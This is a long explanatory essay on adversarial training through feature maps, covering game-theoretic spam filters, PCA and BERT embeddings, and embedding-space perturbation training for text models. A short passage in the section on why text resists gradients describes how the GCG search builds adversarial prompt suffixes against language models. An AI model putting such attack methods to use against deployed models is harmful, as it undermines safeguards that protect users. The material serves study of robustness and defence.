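# Feature maps in adversarial training: why attacks are run on principal components and embeddings, and what is lost

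## How adversarial training works and where a feature map enters

Adversarial training prepares a machine-learning model for people who will try to fool it. The classic example is a spam filter, which learns from past messages which words go with spam. It works well until spammers find out what gets through and rewrite their messages. They add harmless words, swap a suspicious phrase for a synonym, or break up a telltale word with punctuation, and the filter fails on messages unlike those it learned from. In adversarial training, a simulated spammer, called the adversary, alters the training messages in advance, and the filter learns from the altered versions too.

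The adversary can alter the words of an email directly, but many methods use a function called a feature map to turn each email into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and let the adversary alter that instead. Altering a vector is much easier than rewriting an email. But the altered vector may not correspond to any email, and even when it does, it can be hard to tell which words changed. Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter.

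### The game between filter and spammer

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. A loss measures how badly the classifier does on a given input, and is low when it is confidently right and high when it is confidently wrong. Ordinary training picks parameters that make the average loss on the training data small. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that the trained classifier gets it wrong.

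*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was an early paper to describe the problem as a game in which classifier and adversary each have gains and costs. In its simplest version, the spammer gains 20 units for every spam message that gets through and loses one unit for every word added, so adding more than 20 words to a message always results in a net loss. The experiment used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter, which weighed the evidence of each word separately, missed 94 of the original spam messages. After the simulated spammer added words, that filter missed all 481, while a filter that took the spammer's strategy into account missed 93. The last result is somewhat optimistic, since the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and was tested only against the strategy it was designed for.

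In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) start the history of this research with the spam filters and fake fingerprints of the early 2000s. Many accounts date it to 2014, after tiny changes to photographs were found to fool neural networks, which they call a misconception.

The filter of 2004 reasoned backwards, from a message to the originals it might have come from. Adversarial training in its current form is more direct. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as generating adversarial examples throughout training and adding them, with their correct labels, to the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into one formula:

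min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, L is the loss of a classifier with parameters θ, x is an input and y is its correct label. The perturbation δ is the adversary's change to x, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change each pixel of an image by at most a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches S for the perturbation that raises the loss most. E is the average over the data. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

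In practice, the attack and the training alternate. The attack changes the input in several small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss, and moves the input back whenever a step leaves the permitted set. The training program then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, and the attack starts again on the adjusted model. If the loss ends up small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed, but attacks outside S may still succeed. Training does not always achieve this protection even within S. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of them correctly under their strongest attack. NIST adds that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered data.

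The small steps also presuppose that small steps exist. A pixel can become slightly brighter. A word is in an email or it isn't.

### When the two sides want different things

In the min-max formula, the learner loses whatever the adversary gains, but a real attacker's aim is seldom the exact opposite of the learner's. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details, while the email provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail.

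They therefore give the two players separate costs and let them move in turn. The learner leads by committing to a filter. The adversary follows: it sees the filter and changes the data in whatever way costs it least. Its costs include a charge for moving the data far from where they started, so it has a reason to leave most of a message alone. Economists call a contest of this kind a Stackelberg game, hence the name of the Stackelberg prediction game that Brückner and Scheffer build on it. Mathematically it is a bilevel program, one optimisation problem inside another:

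min_w max_{X ∈ R(w)} F(w, X), where R(w) = argmin_X f(w, X)

Here w is the filter the learner chooses, X is the altered data, F is the learner's loss and f is the adversary's. R(w) is the set of the adversary's best responses to w.

The maximum over R(w) matters only when several responses are equally good for the adversary. Suppose a spammer gains the same from any message that reaches an inbox, and two drafts that take equal effort to write both get there. The filter assigns a 45% probability of spam to one draft and 2% to the other. The spammer has no reason to prefer either, but the learner is better off with the first. A common loss function, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is about 0.8 for the first draft and 3.9 for the second. The learner can optimistically assume the spammer will send the first draft or pessimistically prepare for the second.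 Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) take the pessimistic view in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, on the ground that an attacker has no reason to cooperate.

A learner who makes the pessimistic assumption still assumes the adversary has its own aims, and expects the worst only among moves that serve those aims equally well. The min-max formula is more pessimistic because it takes the worst case over all moves in S.

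### One email as three kinds of vector

In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) trained a small filter to tell the spam message "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" from a notice about an order. They then got past the filter by rewording the spam to "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it."

The simplest way to turn such messages into numbers is a binary bag-of-words vector. It has one coordinate for each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 if the word occurs and a 0 if it does not. With a vocabulary of ten words, the three messages look like this:

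| | account | click | compromised | danger | fix | order | recover | thanks | track | your |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reworded spam | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Order notice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is a raw feature space, in which every coordinate is a named quantity, and the rewording appears as four flipped digits. This representation already omits word order. Real vocabularies are far larger. The four email collections that Brückner and Scheffer used had between 214,839 and 582,100 features each, and they applied a map based on principal component analysis before training their filters.

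Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original variables with a smaller number of new ones. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain, each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. The first captures as much of the variance in the data as any such sum can (with weights of fixed overall length), and each later one captures as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with those before it. For an input x the calculation is

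z = Vᵀ(x − μ)

where μ is the average of the training data and each column of V holds the weights for one component. The columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The entries of z are the scores. To go back, one computes the reconstruction

x̂ = μ + Vz

and the difference x − x̂ is what the projection dropped. No other projection onto the same number of dimensions leaves a smaller total squared difference over the training data.

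Two components account for all the variance among the three messages in the table. The spam message becomes (0.75, 1.00), the reworded one (0.75, −1.00) and the order notice (−1.49, 0). The first component separates the account warnings from the order notice, and the second separates the two wordings of the warning. Keeping only the first component, which accounts for 62.5% of the variance, maps both warnings to 0.75. Both then have the same reconstruction, with a value of 0.5 for each of the words "compromised", "danger", "fix" and "recover".

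An embedding is also a vector, but a neural network learns it from large amounts of text, and its coordinates have no names. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, so "account" has the same numbers in "your bank account" and in "on account of the rain". In a contextual embedding, a word's vector depends on the words around it, so the two uses of "account" get different vectors. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces contextual embeddings. It looks up a fixed vector for each piece of text, then revises each vector layer by layer using the others, so an adversary can intervene either before or after context has affected the vectors.

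A whole message can also have a single vector. Benfield and colleagues used BERT to turn each of their emails into a vector of 128 numbers. They compared emails by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The spam message and its rewording scored 0.992. They score only 0.6 as bags of words, because they share six of their ten words. The embedding captures that the two messages mean nearly the same thing, but nobody can identify which coordinate stands for "compromised".

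### Where the adversary can act

An adversary can change the real object, as a spammer does who edits an email and sends it. It can change the raw features alone. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, describe a homeowner who wants a higher valuation and understates the 4 km to the nearest station. The house stays where it is and one named number changes. Or the adversary can skip both and change the mapped vector. Writing φ for the feature map, the loss inside the min-max formula is

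L(θ, φ(x + δ), y)

when the adversary changes the raw features and the map then does its work, and

L(θ, φ(x) + δ, y)

when the adversary moves the mapped point itself. In the second version δ can be as small as one likes and can point in any direction, whatever the original data were. That is the convenience of a feature map.

What is lost by running attacks in the mapped space depends on how mapped points correspond to raw inputs. A preimage of a mapped point is a raw input that φ sends to that point. A point may have exactly one preimage, as when the map only rotates the data. It may have several, as when PCA keeps a single component and both wordings of the warning map to 0.75, or it may have none. A mapped point is reachable if at least one possible input is a preimage of it. Ten words allow 1,024 different bags of words, so at most 1,024 points of the two-component plane are reachable,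 and an adversary that can choose any point in the plane will almost always choose an unreachable one. But Brückner and Scheffer's central theorem assumes that every point in the mapped space is reachable.

With PCA, the difficulty of finding a preimage comes more from the data than from the map. If the raw features could take any value, the reconstruction x̂ would always be a preimage. But when each feature can only mark a word as present or absent, x̂ may not be a valid input.

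In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) treat getting from a vector back to an object as a separate problem. They use "feature mapping" broadly, for any function from objects to vectors, including one that counts the words in an email. They note that most such functions send some different objects to the same vector and leave other vectors with no object at all. Besides finding an object, a realizable attack must also use changes the attacker can actually make, preserve what the object does, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code from a program.

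A reachable point can fail these tests badly. Benfield and colleagues also replaced their spam message with a string of meaningless letters. The adversary's loss, where lower is better for the adversary, was 0.443 for the gibberish and 0.869 for the sensible rewording. A simulated spammer with no other constraint would therefore send the gibberish, even though it can't sell anything.

### Three different losses

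Arguments about feature maps tend to treat three problems as one, though each can occur without the other two. The map may discard information about the input. The perturbed point may not correspond to any possible input. And a person may be unable to say, in named features or words, what the adversary changed and by how much.

Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, a case where the only harm is some lost information. The first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a map that keeps only those two drops a little under 5%. The measurements are lengths, which vary continuously, so a mapped point shifted modestly still matches some possible tooth. Shifts along the first component are also easy to interpret. All its weights have the same sign, so moving along it means a bigger or smaller tooth.

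If PCA keeps all ten dimensions of the ten-word emails, it only shifts and rotates the data, so the reconstruction returns every message exactly. An adversary that nudges the mapped point might produce a reconstruction with 0.7 under "compromised" and 0.3 under "danger". Anyone can see what changed and by how much, but the result doesn't match any possible email, because an email can't contain a fraction of a word.

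The only obstacle can also be decoding, which means turning a vector back into words. Suppose an embedding gives every sentence its own vector, and an adversary's perturbed point falls exactly on the vector of a real sentence. The embedding has discarded nothing and the point is reachable. But without a decoding method, nobody can tell which sentence it is, because there are far too many sentences to try them all.

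In their house-price paper, Benfield and colleagues object to PCA and contextual embeddings because both hide the values the adversary chose. The objection applies better to embeddings than to PCA, because PCA's reconstruction formula always returns a number for every named feature. For PCA, the dispute is over how useful those numbers are.

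## The case for a feature map in games between classifier and adversary

The main argument for letting the adversary move mapped points is that it makes the game between filter and spammer solvable. The game is a bilevel program. Such programs are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Brückner and Scheffer attribute the main difficulty to requiring that the adversary's altered data be possible data. A spammer who has to choose among actual emails may switch to a quite different draft when the filter changes slightly. The learner's loss then jumps, and most optimisation methods fail at jumps because they take small steps downhill. If the adversary can choose any point in the mapped space, its best choice shifts smoothly as the filter changes.

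### What each player pays

A filter in Brückner and Scheffer's game gives an email x the score s = wᵀφ(x), where φ is the feature map and w holds one weight for each coordinate of the mapped space. A positive score means spam. The learner's cost is

F(w, a) = (1/n) Σ L(wᵀaᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

and the adversary's cost is

f(w, a) = (1/n) Σ [ℓ(wᵀaᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖aᵢ − φ(xᵢ)‖²]

The sums run over the n training emails. Email i starts at φ(xᵢ), the adversary moves it to aᵢ, and yᵢ is its correct label. L is the learner's loss and ℓ the adversary's. The term with λ penalises large weights, so that the filter does not fit the accidents of a few hundred emails too closely. The term with ρ charges the adversary for the squared distance it moves each email, and a higher ρ makes every move more expensive. (In the general version each email can have its own weight in the sums, but the experiments gave all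 emails the same weight.)

The adversary represents all senders, including honest ones. In the version that did best in the experiments, its loss is ℓ(s) = log(1 + eˢ), which grows with the score and is nearly zero for very low scores. This loss is the same for spam and legitimate mail, since no sender wants a filter to block their messages.

### One best move for each email

Suppose the learner has fixed w. The adversary can then treat each email separately and look for the point a that minimises

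ℓ(wᵀa) + (ρ/2)‖a − φ(x)‖²

The loss depends on a only through the score wᵀa. Moving at right angles to w adds distance without changing the score, so the adversary moves only along w. To find out how far, one sets the derivative to zero:

ℓ′(wᵀa) w + ρ(a − φ(x)) = 0

This rearranges to

a = φ(x) + τw, where τ = −ℓ′(wᵀa)/ρ

τ is a single number for each email. It is negative whenever the adversary's loss rises with the score, so the email moves against w, towards lower scores. The loss is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards, and the squared distance bends upwards in every direction, so their sum has exactly one lowest point, which is the best point for the adversary.

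For example, if an email has a score of 2 (an 88% probability of spam), with ‖w‖² = 4 and ρ = 1, then the solution is τ = −0.5. The adversary moves the email a distance of 1, which lowers its score to 0, a 50% probability of spam. The adversary's cost falls from 2.13 to 1.19, of which 0.5 is the penalty for the move. Moving the email twice as far would lower the score to −2 but raise the cost back to 2.13, the same as leaving the email unchanged.

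The learner prepares for the worst of the adversary's best responses. The feature map may send several emails to the best point a, but the filter scores only mapped points, so these emails all get the same score. The learner's loss is then the same whichever one the spammer sends, so the bilevel program doesn't need the inner maximum.

What remains is an ordinary optimisation problem, which Brückner and Scheffer state as their Theorem 1:

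minimise (1/n) Σ L(sᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over w and all the τᵢ,

subject to τᵢ = −ℓ′(sᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²)/ρ for every email i

The attack changes the score of email i from sᵢ to sᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². The learner trains on these post-attack scores, and the constraints ensure that each move is the one the adversary would choose. If the losses are smooth, standard software can find a solution, though it may be only a local optimum.

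The theorem requires the adversary's loss ℓ to be convex and differentiable. This rules out the most hostile adversary, whose loss is the learner's loss with its sign reversed, because a convex curve turned upside down is not convex unless it is a straight line. An adversary with the linear loss ℓ(s) = s is at the other extreme. The slope of this loss is always 1, so τ = −1/ρ for every email and every score drops by ‖w‖²/ρ. If the learner uses the loss of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a wide margin between the two classes, the game reduces to an SVM with uneven margins. This method was already known, and it requires spam to clear the boundary by more than legitimate mail does.

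### Why the map was a form of PCA

Nothing in the derivation depends on which map φ is. Brückner and Scheffer chose a version of PCA mainly for speed. It starts from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. They used the linear kernel, xᵀx′, which for binary word vectors simply counts the words two emails share. The spam message about a compromised account, its rewording and the order notice each contain five words of the ten-word vocabulary. The two warnings share three words, and each shares two with the order notice. The kernel matrix K collects these counts:

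| | Spam | Reworded spam | Order notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Reworded spam | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Order notice | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The kernel PCA map is

φ(x) = K^(−1/2) [k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ)]ᵀ

The feature map gives each email one number per training email. With three training emails, the ten digits of each message become three numbers, and in the experiments up to 582,100 digits became 400 numbers. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, prove that the inner product of any two mapped training emails equals their kernel value. The three mapped messages therefore still have the inner products 5, 3 and 2, and the distances between them are unchanged.

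The game needs only the kernel matrix, because the best w is a weighted sum of the mapped training emails and the matrix therefore determines every training score and ‖w‖². This is why Brückner and Scheffer obtained the same solution from the original word vectors, the kernel matrix alone and the PCA coordinates. The PCA version was generally the fastest for training sets of moderate size. This map keeps all the components; keeping fewer would discard information about the training emails.

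In this game, PCA cannot cause any weakness in the filter, because the filter is the same without it. Any weakness must come from the adversary being able to move points anywhere, as it can in all three versions.

### How the filters did on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of email: 169,612 messages from an email provider (2007 to 2010), 128,117 from public mailing lists with spam added (1999 to 2006), 108,178 newsletters and other messages of their own (2005 to 2010), and 75,496 from a public benchmark that spans only three months of 2007. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages for training from the 4,000 oldest in each collection, and repeated the draw 20 times. They divided the later messages into 20 consecutive periods and calculated the F-measure for each period. The F-measure is high only if a filter catches most of the spam and blocks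 little else.

Four collections with 20 periods each give 80 comparisons between any two methods. A method wins a comparison if its F-measure is higher by a statistically significant margin. *Prediction Games*, Brückner's 2012 doctoral thesis, reports the comparisons again with some different figures. The table gives wins and losses for the Stackelberg filter whose adversary has the logistic loss log(1 + eˢ).

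| Opponent | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69–6 | 63–5 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57–5 | 68–5 |
| SVM trained against worst-case changes to features | 30–18 | 56–1 |
| Logistic regression for a game with simultaneous moves | 16–14 | not included |
| Stackelberg filter, worst-case adversary | 48–9 | 48–9 |
| Stackelberg filter, linear adversary | 23–10 | 23–10 |

The filter clearly beat logistic regression and the SVM, which both ignored the adversary. It did so in both publications, even though logistic regression beat the SVM 44–6 in 2011 and lost to it 2–40 in 2012. The filter had little advantage on the three-month benchmark, probably because spam hardly changed in that time. The advantage was largest for small training sets and shrank as Brückner and Scheffer increased the number of training emails towards 3,200, while the extra computing time grew.

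The most interesting comparison for the argument about feature maps is with the SVM trained against worst-case changes. Its adversary rescaled features in 2011, but in Brückner's thesis it removed them, which for a spammer means deleting words. A real spammer can do that, yet the filter trained on movements in the mapped space won 56 comparisons against this SVM and lost one. This shows that limiting an adversary to realistic changes doesn't automatically produce a better filter. It doesn't isolate the effect of the map, because the deleting adversary also aimed for maximum damage and could not add words.

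The spammers in these collections had never seen the filters being tested and were responding to whatever filters were in use at the time, so the tests measure how well each method copes with the general drift of spam. Brückner and colleagues also ran a test with a simulated adversary that does respond to the filter, using the game with simultaneous moves. On the email provider's messages, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 on unchanged data and 0.912 after the attack. The filter trained for the game scored 0.924 and 0.925. The attack barely changed its score, but on unchanged data it was about three points worse than logistic regression. The adversary again moved mapped points, so the experiment did not test the filter on rewritten emails.

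They also had trouble setting the penalty ρ. They tried to tune it on messages slightly newer than the training set, but its value made almost no difference on those messages, though it did matter for later mail. It is evidently hard to estimate how much spammers will change their messages from what they have sent so far.

### How many words the simulated senders changed

Brückner and Scheffer also counted the words that the adversary added and deleted. These are the averages per email for the logistic adversary:

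| Price ρ | Spam: added | Spam: deleted | Legitimate: added | Legitimate: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The pattern is plausible. Honest senders change almost nothing, although the adversary's cost function does not distinguish legitimate email from spam. This follows from the formula for τ, because legitimate emails already have low scores, where the slope of the adversary's loss is close to zero, so moving them gains little. Changes also become fewer as ρ rises, though not in proportion. From the top row to the bottom, ρ rises by a factor of 256, while additions to spam fall by a factor of 18.

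The table's numbers are probably not counts of whole words, so they may not fully answer the complaint that nobody can tell what an adversary did in the mapped space. Brückner presents the count as similar to the one for simultaneous moves, for which Brückner and colleagues give a formula. It sums the increases over all word coordinates to get the additions and the decreases to get the deletions, without rounding. Raising a hundred words by 0.1 each would count as ten additions. The squared distance even encourages this spreading, because a hundred changes of 0.1 add up to 100 × 0.1² = 1 unit of squared distance, the same as adding one whole word.

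With a linear kernel, the adversary's best move can also be written in word coordinates as x + τw, so every email shifts in the same direction. The adversary lowers the value of each word that has a positive weight and raises that of each word with a negative weight, whether or not the email contains the word. If "recover" has a positive weight, an email without that word ends up with a negative value for it. The move is readable in a sense, but anyone who knows the filter's weights already knows it, apart from its length, and one learns very little from it about how a spammer would rewrite a particular message.

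Recovering the altered data is even harder for a general kernel, because it requires the inverse of the feature map. Brückner and Scheffer write that "this is not a restriction as we are interested in the predictive model". They are right for training a filter, because nobody has to send the altered emails. But if nobody looks at those emails, the only evidence that the adversary behaves like a spammer is the filter's performance on later mail.

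### What the surjectivity assumption leaves out

Theorem 1 also requires φ to be surjective, which means that every point in the mapped space must be reachable. This is reasonable when the raw features are measurements that can take any value, because a linear map onto fewer dimensions can then reach every point. But the email provider's 541,713 binary word features, like the ten-word vocabulary, allow only finitely many bags of words, which cannot fill a continuous space. Allowing fractions of words between 0 and 1 wouldn't be enough either, because the reachable points would still be confined to a bounded region.

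A feature map sends a finite set of emails to a finite set of points. The continuity comes from assuming that the adversary may also use all the points in between. Brückner and colleagues are fairly open about this assumption in their paper on simultaneous moves, where they "notionally" define the set of available points as a ball that can be as large as one likes. Benfield and colleagues, whose 2024 model keeps the data in the raw feature space, however, describe the map as the step that lets binary word vectors be represented in a continuous space.

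In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer introduced the theorem by saying that they were solving a special case of the bilevel program. Brückner's thesis instead calls this problem a relaxed version, which is a better description when the data are words. Relaxing a problem means dropping a constraint to make it easier, and the constraint dropped here is that the altered emails must exist.

In the earlier example, the adversary's best move took the email from a score of 2 to a score of 0. Suppose no email exists at that point, and the only options are the original and a redraft directly along w with a score of −2. Both give the adversary the same objective value, 2.13, so it has two best responses. With the usual logistic loss, the learner's loss is 0.13 if the spammer sends the original and 2.13 if the spammer sends the redraft. The worst-case choice between them matters again, and a slight change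 in w can make the adversary jump from one to the other, which the map was supposed to prevent.

In the relaxed game the learner expects a score of 0 and a loss of 0.69, but the real spammer can do three times as much damage despite having fewer options than the imaginary one. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, where removing an opponent's options never makes you worse off. Here the adversary has its own costs. It would choose the imaginary point for a moderate gain, but without that point it may choose one that is much worse for the learner. Real emails can therefore do more damage than the relaxed solution predicts. The tests on later mail are evidence that this solution is often a useful approximation, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

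### Limiting the adversary by similarity of meaning

With a linear kernel, the squared distance between two training emails is the number of words on which they differ, so every changed word counts the same. Replacing "compromised" with "hacked" moves an email as far as replacing it with "geranium", although only "hacked" leaves the spammer with a working message. An embedding might do better, because it can place texts close together even when they share few words. Distances in a mapped space may therefore better reflect what a spammer cares about, which is a second argument for working there, separate from solvability.

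Benfield and colleagues build on this idea in their 2025 model, which uses BERT embeddings and replaces the price on movement with a fixed limit. The bilevel program is

min_w max_{X ∈ S(w)} F(w, X), where S(w) = argmin_X f(w, X) subject to cos(Xᵢ, Xᵢ⁰) ≥ δ for every i

Xᵢ⁰ is the original vector of email i, Xᵢ is the adversary's version, and δ is the lowest cosine similarity allowed between them. The adversary controls only a few emails. The learner minimizes F, the loss on these emails plus the loss on all the untouched training emails. The adversary minimizes f, the logistic loss with the labels swapped, so it tries to make spam look legitimate.

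Their example of the compromised account explains why a limit is needed. Without one, the simulated spammer would send the nonsense string instead of the sensible rewording. But the string has a cosine similarity of only 0.735 to the original spam, compared with 0.992 for the rewording, so a limit of 0.9 permits the rewording and excludes the nonsense. (With natural logarithms, the adversary's losses of 0.443 for the nonsense and 0.869 for the rewording correspond to spam probabilities of 36% and 58%. The rewording therefore gets through only if the filter's threshold for blocking is above the usual 50%.)

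Two similarity scores are not much evidence that cosine similarity tracks meaning. The nonsense string scored 0.735 on a scale from −1 to 1, so high scores are evidently easy to get, and Benfield and colleagues give no score for two sensible emails about different things. If the order notice also scored above 0.9 against the spam, the adversary could turn one into the other without breaking the limit. Sentences with opposite meanings may also score high, because BERT learned its vectors largely by predicting missing words from their context, and words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts. "Your account is safe" might be about as close to the original as "your account is in danger", but it would give the recipient no reason to click.

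The example also starts with a sentence that a person writes and BERT turns into a vector, whereas training optimises the vector directly. Training has no step that turns the optimised vector back into an email, so there is no way to check whether the adversary kept its message. A vector can be within 0.9 of a real email's vector without belonging to any text.

Another weakness of cosine similarity as a limit on the adversary is that it measures only direction. Doubling a vector's length doubles its score but leaves its cosine with the original unchanged. Once the adversary has found a permitted direction in which the score is negative, it can bring its loss as close to zero as it likes by lengthening the vector. It therefore has no best response, because a longer vector always does better. The numerical method stops when progress stalls. BERT accepts only texts of limited length, so it has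 finitely many possible inputs, and vectors beyond a certain length correspond to none of them. The squared distance of 2011 avoids this problem because it also penalizes changes in length.

Benfield and colleagues argue that the 2011 method cannot use cosine similarity, partly because the set of permitted vectors is not convex. Their proof of non-convexity uses vectors that point away from the original, which are permitted only if the similarity limit δ is negative. They tested only positive limits, for which the permitted vectors form a convex cone around the original. The 2011 theorem still doesn't apply, because it requires an unrestricted space and a cost function with a unique optimum, but the new problem is less irregular than they suggest.

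They tested the new model on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006 and on genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories posted up to 2012. They trained on the earliest 2,000 texts in each collection and tested on the later years. BERT turned each text into 512 numbers. The adversary controlled 1, 2, 5 or 10 of the training texts, with δ at 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. The new model beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both collections. The 2011 model, given the same BERT vectors, generally did worse than the new model on the emails, except in 2006, and struggled to beat ordinary logistic regression on the reviews.

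These results somewhat overstate performance, because Benfield and colleagues show the best classifier for each year, which can be picked only by knowing how each one did that year. When they ran each setting from 100 random starting points, the median filter stayed close to the ordinary one. The largest difference they report is 0.0214, on a performance score from 0 to 1. This figure combines the differences from all the test years, so the median cannot have moved by more than about 0.02 in any single year.

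They suggest that the 2011 model did badly on the reviews because it measures movement by ordinary distance, while cosine similarity suits BERT. But the two measures differ only in how they treat length. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so both measures rank all changes in the same order. Other differences between the models could explain the gap. One sets a fixed limit on movement while the other penalizes it, and one lets the adversary move only a few texts while the other lets it move all of them.

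The results for different limits are harder to reconcile with the idea that the adversary is rewording its emails. The loosest limit, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median performance. Benfield and colleagues chose 0.999 for their final comparison, and the filters were much more consistent across starting points than with their earlier model, which had no limit. A cosine of 0.999 allows the vector to turn by only 2.6 degrees. The rewording in their example scored 0.992, an angle of about 7 degrees, so this limit would have ruled it out. The comparison is only rough, because the example used vectors of 128 numbers and the experiments used vectors of 512. Still, the adversary in the final test may not have been able to change a phrase.

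## The case for attacking embeddings when training language models

Brückner and Scheffer used a feature map to make a game solvable. In neural networks that read or write text, a feature map also allows attacks that take small steps, which aren't possible on the words themselves. Researchers have attacked embeddings during training since at least 2016, first to make text classifiers more accurate and later to make chatbots harder to misuse.

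### Why text resists gradients

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) note in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that such vectors do not allow infinitesimal changes.

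The gradient of the loss is a vector of slopes, one for each number in the input, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An attacker can compute these slopes for one-hot vectors too, and use them to guess which replacement tokens might work. But slopes are only reliable for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the attacker still has to test the replacements. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to append 20 tokens to a prompt. A widely used search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the slopes to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on hundreds of candidates at every step.

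Once the network has looked up the tokens' embeddings, it computes only with numbers that can take any value. Someone with access to the network's internals can therefore move the embeddings directly along the gradient instead of changing the tokens.

### The attack and the training loop

Let s be the embeddings of a text, joined into one long vector, and let g be the gradient of the loss L at s. For a small perturbation r,

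L(s + r) ≈ L(s) + gᵀr

Of all perturbations with a length of at most ε, the one that makes the right-hand side largest points straight along g:

r = εg/‖g‖

For example, if g is (3, −4) and ε is 0.1, then ‖g‖ is 5, r is (0.06, −0.08) and the loss rises by about 0.5. The attack takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

The approximation gets worse with distance, so a stronger attack takes several shorter steps of length α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

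δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + αgₜ/‖gₜ‖)

Here gₜ is the gradient at s + δₜ. The projection Π shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε and leaves the others unchanged. With ε = 0.1, for example, Π shrinks (0.09, −0.12), which has length 0.15, to (0.06, −0.08). Mądry and colleagues' attack on pixels follows the same pattern.

Adversarial training on embeddings then runs as a loop:

1. Take a batch of texts with their correct outputs and look up the embeddings.
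2. Start with a perturbation of zero, or a small random one.
3. Compute the gradient, take a step and project. Repeat this K times.
4. Keep the perturbation fixed and adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed embeddings, usually with some unperturbed texts mixed in.
5. Go on to the next batch and attack the adjusted model.

Embeddings can grow longer during adversarial training, which defeats its purpose because a perturbation of fixed length then has less effect. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a standard size.

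### An aid to accuracy before it was a defence

Miyato and colleagues used their method as a regulariser, a technique that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. They say it is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and a real attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

The main test was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, was trained on 25,000 labelled reviews. One-step perturbations of the word embeddings cut its error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. A variant called virtual adversarial training uses the perturbation that changes the model's output most, whatever the correct answer is. It needs no labels, so 50,000 unlabelled reviews could be added, and the error rate fell to 5.91%. Random perturbations helped less, giving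 error rates of 7.20% when applied to the labelled reviews alone and 6.78% when the unlabelled ones were added. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient and hardly affects the loss.

The method also helped with product reviews, news stories and encyclopaedia pages. However, the virtual variant raised the error rate on very short film reviews from 17.9% to 19.1%.

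The training also changed the embeddings. "Bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" before the training and the nineteenth-nearest afterwards. This reduced the problem of opposites having similar vectors, at least for words that matter to the task.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) extended adversarial training to larger models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, and to multi-step attacks. Each backward pass of an attack can also supply the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Standard multi-step training updates the parameters using only the gradient from the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all K steps and then updates the model once, so the model also learns from the intermediate perturbations.

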